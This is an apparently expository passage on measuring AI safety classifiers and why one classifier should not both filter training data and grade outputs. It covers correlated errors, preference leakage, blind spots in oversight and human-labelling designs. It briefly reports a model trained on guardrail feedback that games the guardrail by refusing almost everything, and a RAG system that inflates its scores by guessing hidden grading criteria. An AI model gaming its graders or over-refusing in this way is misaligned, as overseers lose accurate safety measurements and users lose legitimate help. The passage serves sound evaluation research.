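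Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

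Those were knowledge questions, but judges show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a classifier called Jev against three language models on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had rated. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap may come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

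Safety classifiers often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a kappa below 0.2 for most pairs of four toxicity and harm classifiers, and suggests that the few higher values reflect shared training data or design. Stranisci and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.60 between the guardrails Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but only 0.30 between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard.

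Two classifiers may disagree because their policies differ and still miss the same coded insult, so low agreement doesn't prove that they make different mistakes. The developer needs to know how many of the first classifier's misses the second one catches, and measuring that requires human labels.

### Models trained on approved text

The same problem can affect a model trained on the filtered data. A filter removes the kinds of harm it detects and leaves the others for the model to learn from.

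Suppose 4% of a model's responses are blatantly harmful and 1% are subtly harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the blatant harm and 10% of the subtle harm, so it flags 3.9% of responses, ignoring false positives. The developer then retrains the model on text the classifier has approved, which cuts blatant harm to 0.4% of responses and leaves subtle harm at 1%. The flagged rate falls to 0.48%, a drop of 88%, while the actual rate of harmful responses falls from 5% to 1.4%, a drop of 72%.

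The model is safer, but by less than the score suggests. The classifier's recall has fallen from 78% to 34% because most of the remaining harm is the kind it misses. A developer who used the old recall to correct the new score would estimate a violation rate of 0.6%, less than half the true figure.

Retraining can also lower the classifier's recall by changing how the model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in output style alone could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

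#### The 2021 toxicity experiments

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API, then graded the models with Perspective too. They say they chose it as the filter because it most closely matched the automatic test. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

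| Highest score allowed in training data | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Adding a filter on the model's output and steering the model away from toxic text lowered the figures in the last row to 8% and 1%. The researchers used a different classifier for the output filter so that the same one wouldn't both filter and grade.

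At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model. Their toxicity ratings also fell, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest treatments, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score lower might therefore have removed harmless text about gay people without making the model any less toxic.

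Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When prompted with tweets, the same model produced a high-scoring continuation for 22% of tweets in African American English and 14% of tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in the continuations for both dialects, though they read only 100 for each.

The experiment is better evidence that a score can stop being useful than that filtering hides a classifier's misses. The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly over false alarms, which make up a larger share of any classifier's flags once real violations become rare. Measuring hidden misses would have required many more ratings of low-scoring text, but the researchers deliberately included extra high-scoring continuations, though they adjusted the averages to compensate.

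#### Double use in newer safety training

Researchers still use one classifier for both jobs. For *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model wrote five responses to each of 50,000 requests. The researchers kept a request only if Llama Guard rated all five responses safe, and trained two smaller models on 40,000 of the resulting request-response pairs. They then used Llama Guard to grade those models. On one set of harmful requests, it rated 53% of the first model's responses safe, up from 36% before training, and 62% of the second's, up from 47%.

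Llama Guard agreed with 88% of the 272 human labels the researchers checked it against. But the labelled responses came from models that had not yet trained on data Llama Guard approved, so the check doesn't show whether it was as accurate on responses from models that had. Models trained on the researchers' dataset did not score highest, even though Llama Guard both filtered the data and graded the results. Models trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests scored higher, at 95% and 98%, though they became worse at some mathematics and coding tests.

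Training a model directly on a classifier's verdicts exploits the classifier's weaknesses more than filtering does. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small model trained only on a guardrail's feedback learned to pass the guardrail by refusing almost everything.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model even if it never filtered that model's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when one model writes training data and the same model, or a related one, later judges the model trained on it.

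GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models, or "teachers", judge the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers in a pair. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. The published figures average the scores of both students in a pair.

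The table gives the results for Mistral 7B students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. In the inheritance test, the students instead trained on answers from a model that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini answers.

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
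| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Not every pair of models showed leakage. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though each judged its own student. Leakage rose steadily with the share of the training data that the teacher had written, with no clear safe level.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so the bias did not depend on explicit recognition. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher from the answers was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

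These judges chose the better of two general answers, not the safer one. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers, so it may also be lower when a judge applies a precise safety policy. The teachers in this study also wrote the training text, whereas a filter only selects it. The result is most relevant to a developer who uses one model both to write example refusals and to grade the refusals of a model trained on them.

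### One classifier for a library and its answers

A RAG operator might use one classifier to check both documents at entry and answers before delivery. Suppose 1,000 harmful passages reach the entry check and the classifier misses 100 of them. If the chatbot repeats each of those 100 in an answer, a different classifier with 90% recall, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would let about ten through. The same classifier could let through nearly all 100. It might catch some because the chatbot rewords the passages and the users' questions add context, but the operator shouldn't count on two layers of protection.

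Tests of search and citation show that using the same model to select results and grade them can inflate scores. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reordered the results of 60 search systems using Umbrela, a language-model tool that rates how relevant a document is, then graded the new rankings with Umbrela too. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people judged relevance. Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, up from 8% before the reordering.

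The reordering did improve the results, according to the human judges. A good evaluator can therefore be worth using inside a system, as long as something else grades the system.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system that discarded any sentence that failed the grader's own groundedness test, which checks whether the cited document supports the sentence. The grader's score for citations rose from 0.83 to 0.99. In a separate competition where people checked the citations, different versions of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The two competitions used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the filtering inflated the grader's score.

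A model can judge its own answers fairly when it has a source to check them against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), three models answered questions from passages that contained planted errors, then judged their own and each other's answers against the original passages. Models caught the planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other judges did, and the difference of 0.5 percentage points could easily be chance. But these judges had the correct passages. If the entry check lets in a false passage, the answer check won't have a correct one to compare against.

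### Independent grading and its limits

#### A grader from another family

The simplest remedy is to grade with a model that has a different developer, base model, and training labels. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to grade the models trained on Qwen 3 32B's ratings, and Qwen to grade those trained on GPT-5 mini's. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that using a grader from another model family, along with checks against source documents, protected a RAG evaluation from circular results.

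Using a grader from a different model family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even across families and after accounting for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so finding an independent grader may get harder. Taking a vote among several graders doesn't help with texts that all of them misjudge.

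#### Human labels on flagged and unflagged text

People need to read unflagged text as well as flagged text. In *Bielik Guard* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, people labelled every text that at least one classifier had flagged, but those labels can't show what all the classifiers missed.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, used a better design. People labelled 500 flagged and unflagged responses without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. Hiding the verdict matters because people who see a model's label first tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, who point this out, suggest inserting some deliberately wrong labels to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

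When harm is rare, the main obstacle is the time it takes people to read enough documents. In the filtered collection from the start of this section, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten harmful ones. Reading the sample at a minute per document would take 167 hours, and the estimate of how many harmful documents remained in the collection could still be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. A second classifier can pick out the documents most likely to be harmful, but people still need to read a random sample of the rest.

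#### Hidden test prompts

Keeping test prompts secret, as AILuminate does, stops a developer from training on them. It doesn't help if the classifier that filtered the training data also grades the responses, because it will miss the same kinds of harm in both, whatever the prompts are. If the grader is secret too, as AILuminate's is, outsiders can't check its grades.

A system can also guess secret grading criteria. In *Insider Knowledge*, the graders checked for facts on a list that people had written without a language model's help, and the RAG system still guessed some of them. When the researchers gave the system the whole list, to simulate a perfect guess, along with the grader's instructions, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. If a developer has a language model write the hidden prompts, other language models will probably come up with similar ones.

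#### A fixed grader version

Comparing models over time requires using the same version of the grader, but the developer may not control which version is available. Gemini 1.5 became unavailable during the preference leakage study, so the researchers had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge in a later experiment.

A grader that stays the same can become less accurate as the models it grades change, as in the example where recall fell from 78% to 34%. The developer therefore has to keep checking it against new human labels. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), a study of a robot safety leaderboard, recommends publishing the evaluator's exact version and keeping detailed records so that anyone can rescore old results with a new evaluator. A developer who saves every response can run the old and new graders on responses from both the old and new models, to tell a change in the model from a change in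 the grader.

### The case for keeping one classifier

Using one classifier throughout keeps the policy consistent. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that safety policies differ among both guardrails and test datasets. If a hospital filters its library with a classifier that allows dosage advice and grades the answers with one that forbids it, the second will flag many answers the hospital wants. The hospital then couldn't tell how much of the flagged rate came from missed harm and how much from the difference between the two policies.

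A single classifier needs only one set of human labels. Running it again on a collection it has already filtered is also a useful test of the software. If it flags anything, then the filter skipped some documents, someone added new ones, or the settings changed. But reporting the result of this second run as a violation rate is a mistake.

Developers can usually filter and grade with different models under the same policy. A judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the operator, so it can apply the written rules that another model used for filtering. The two models may still interpret a vague rule differently, and the developer can use those cases to clarify the rule. Both models will also share any gaps in the policy. If it doesn't mention fraud, neither model is instructed to flag it, and human reviewers using the same policy may let it through too.
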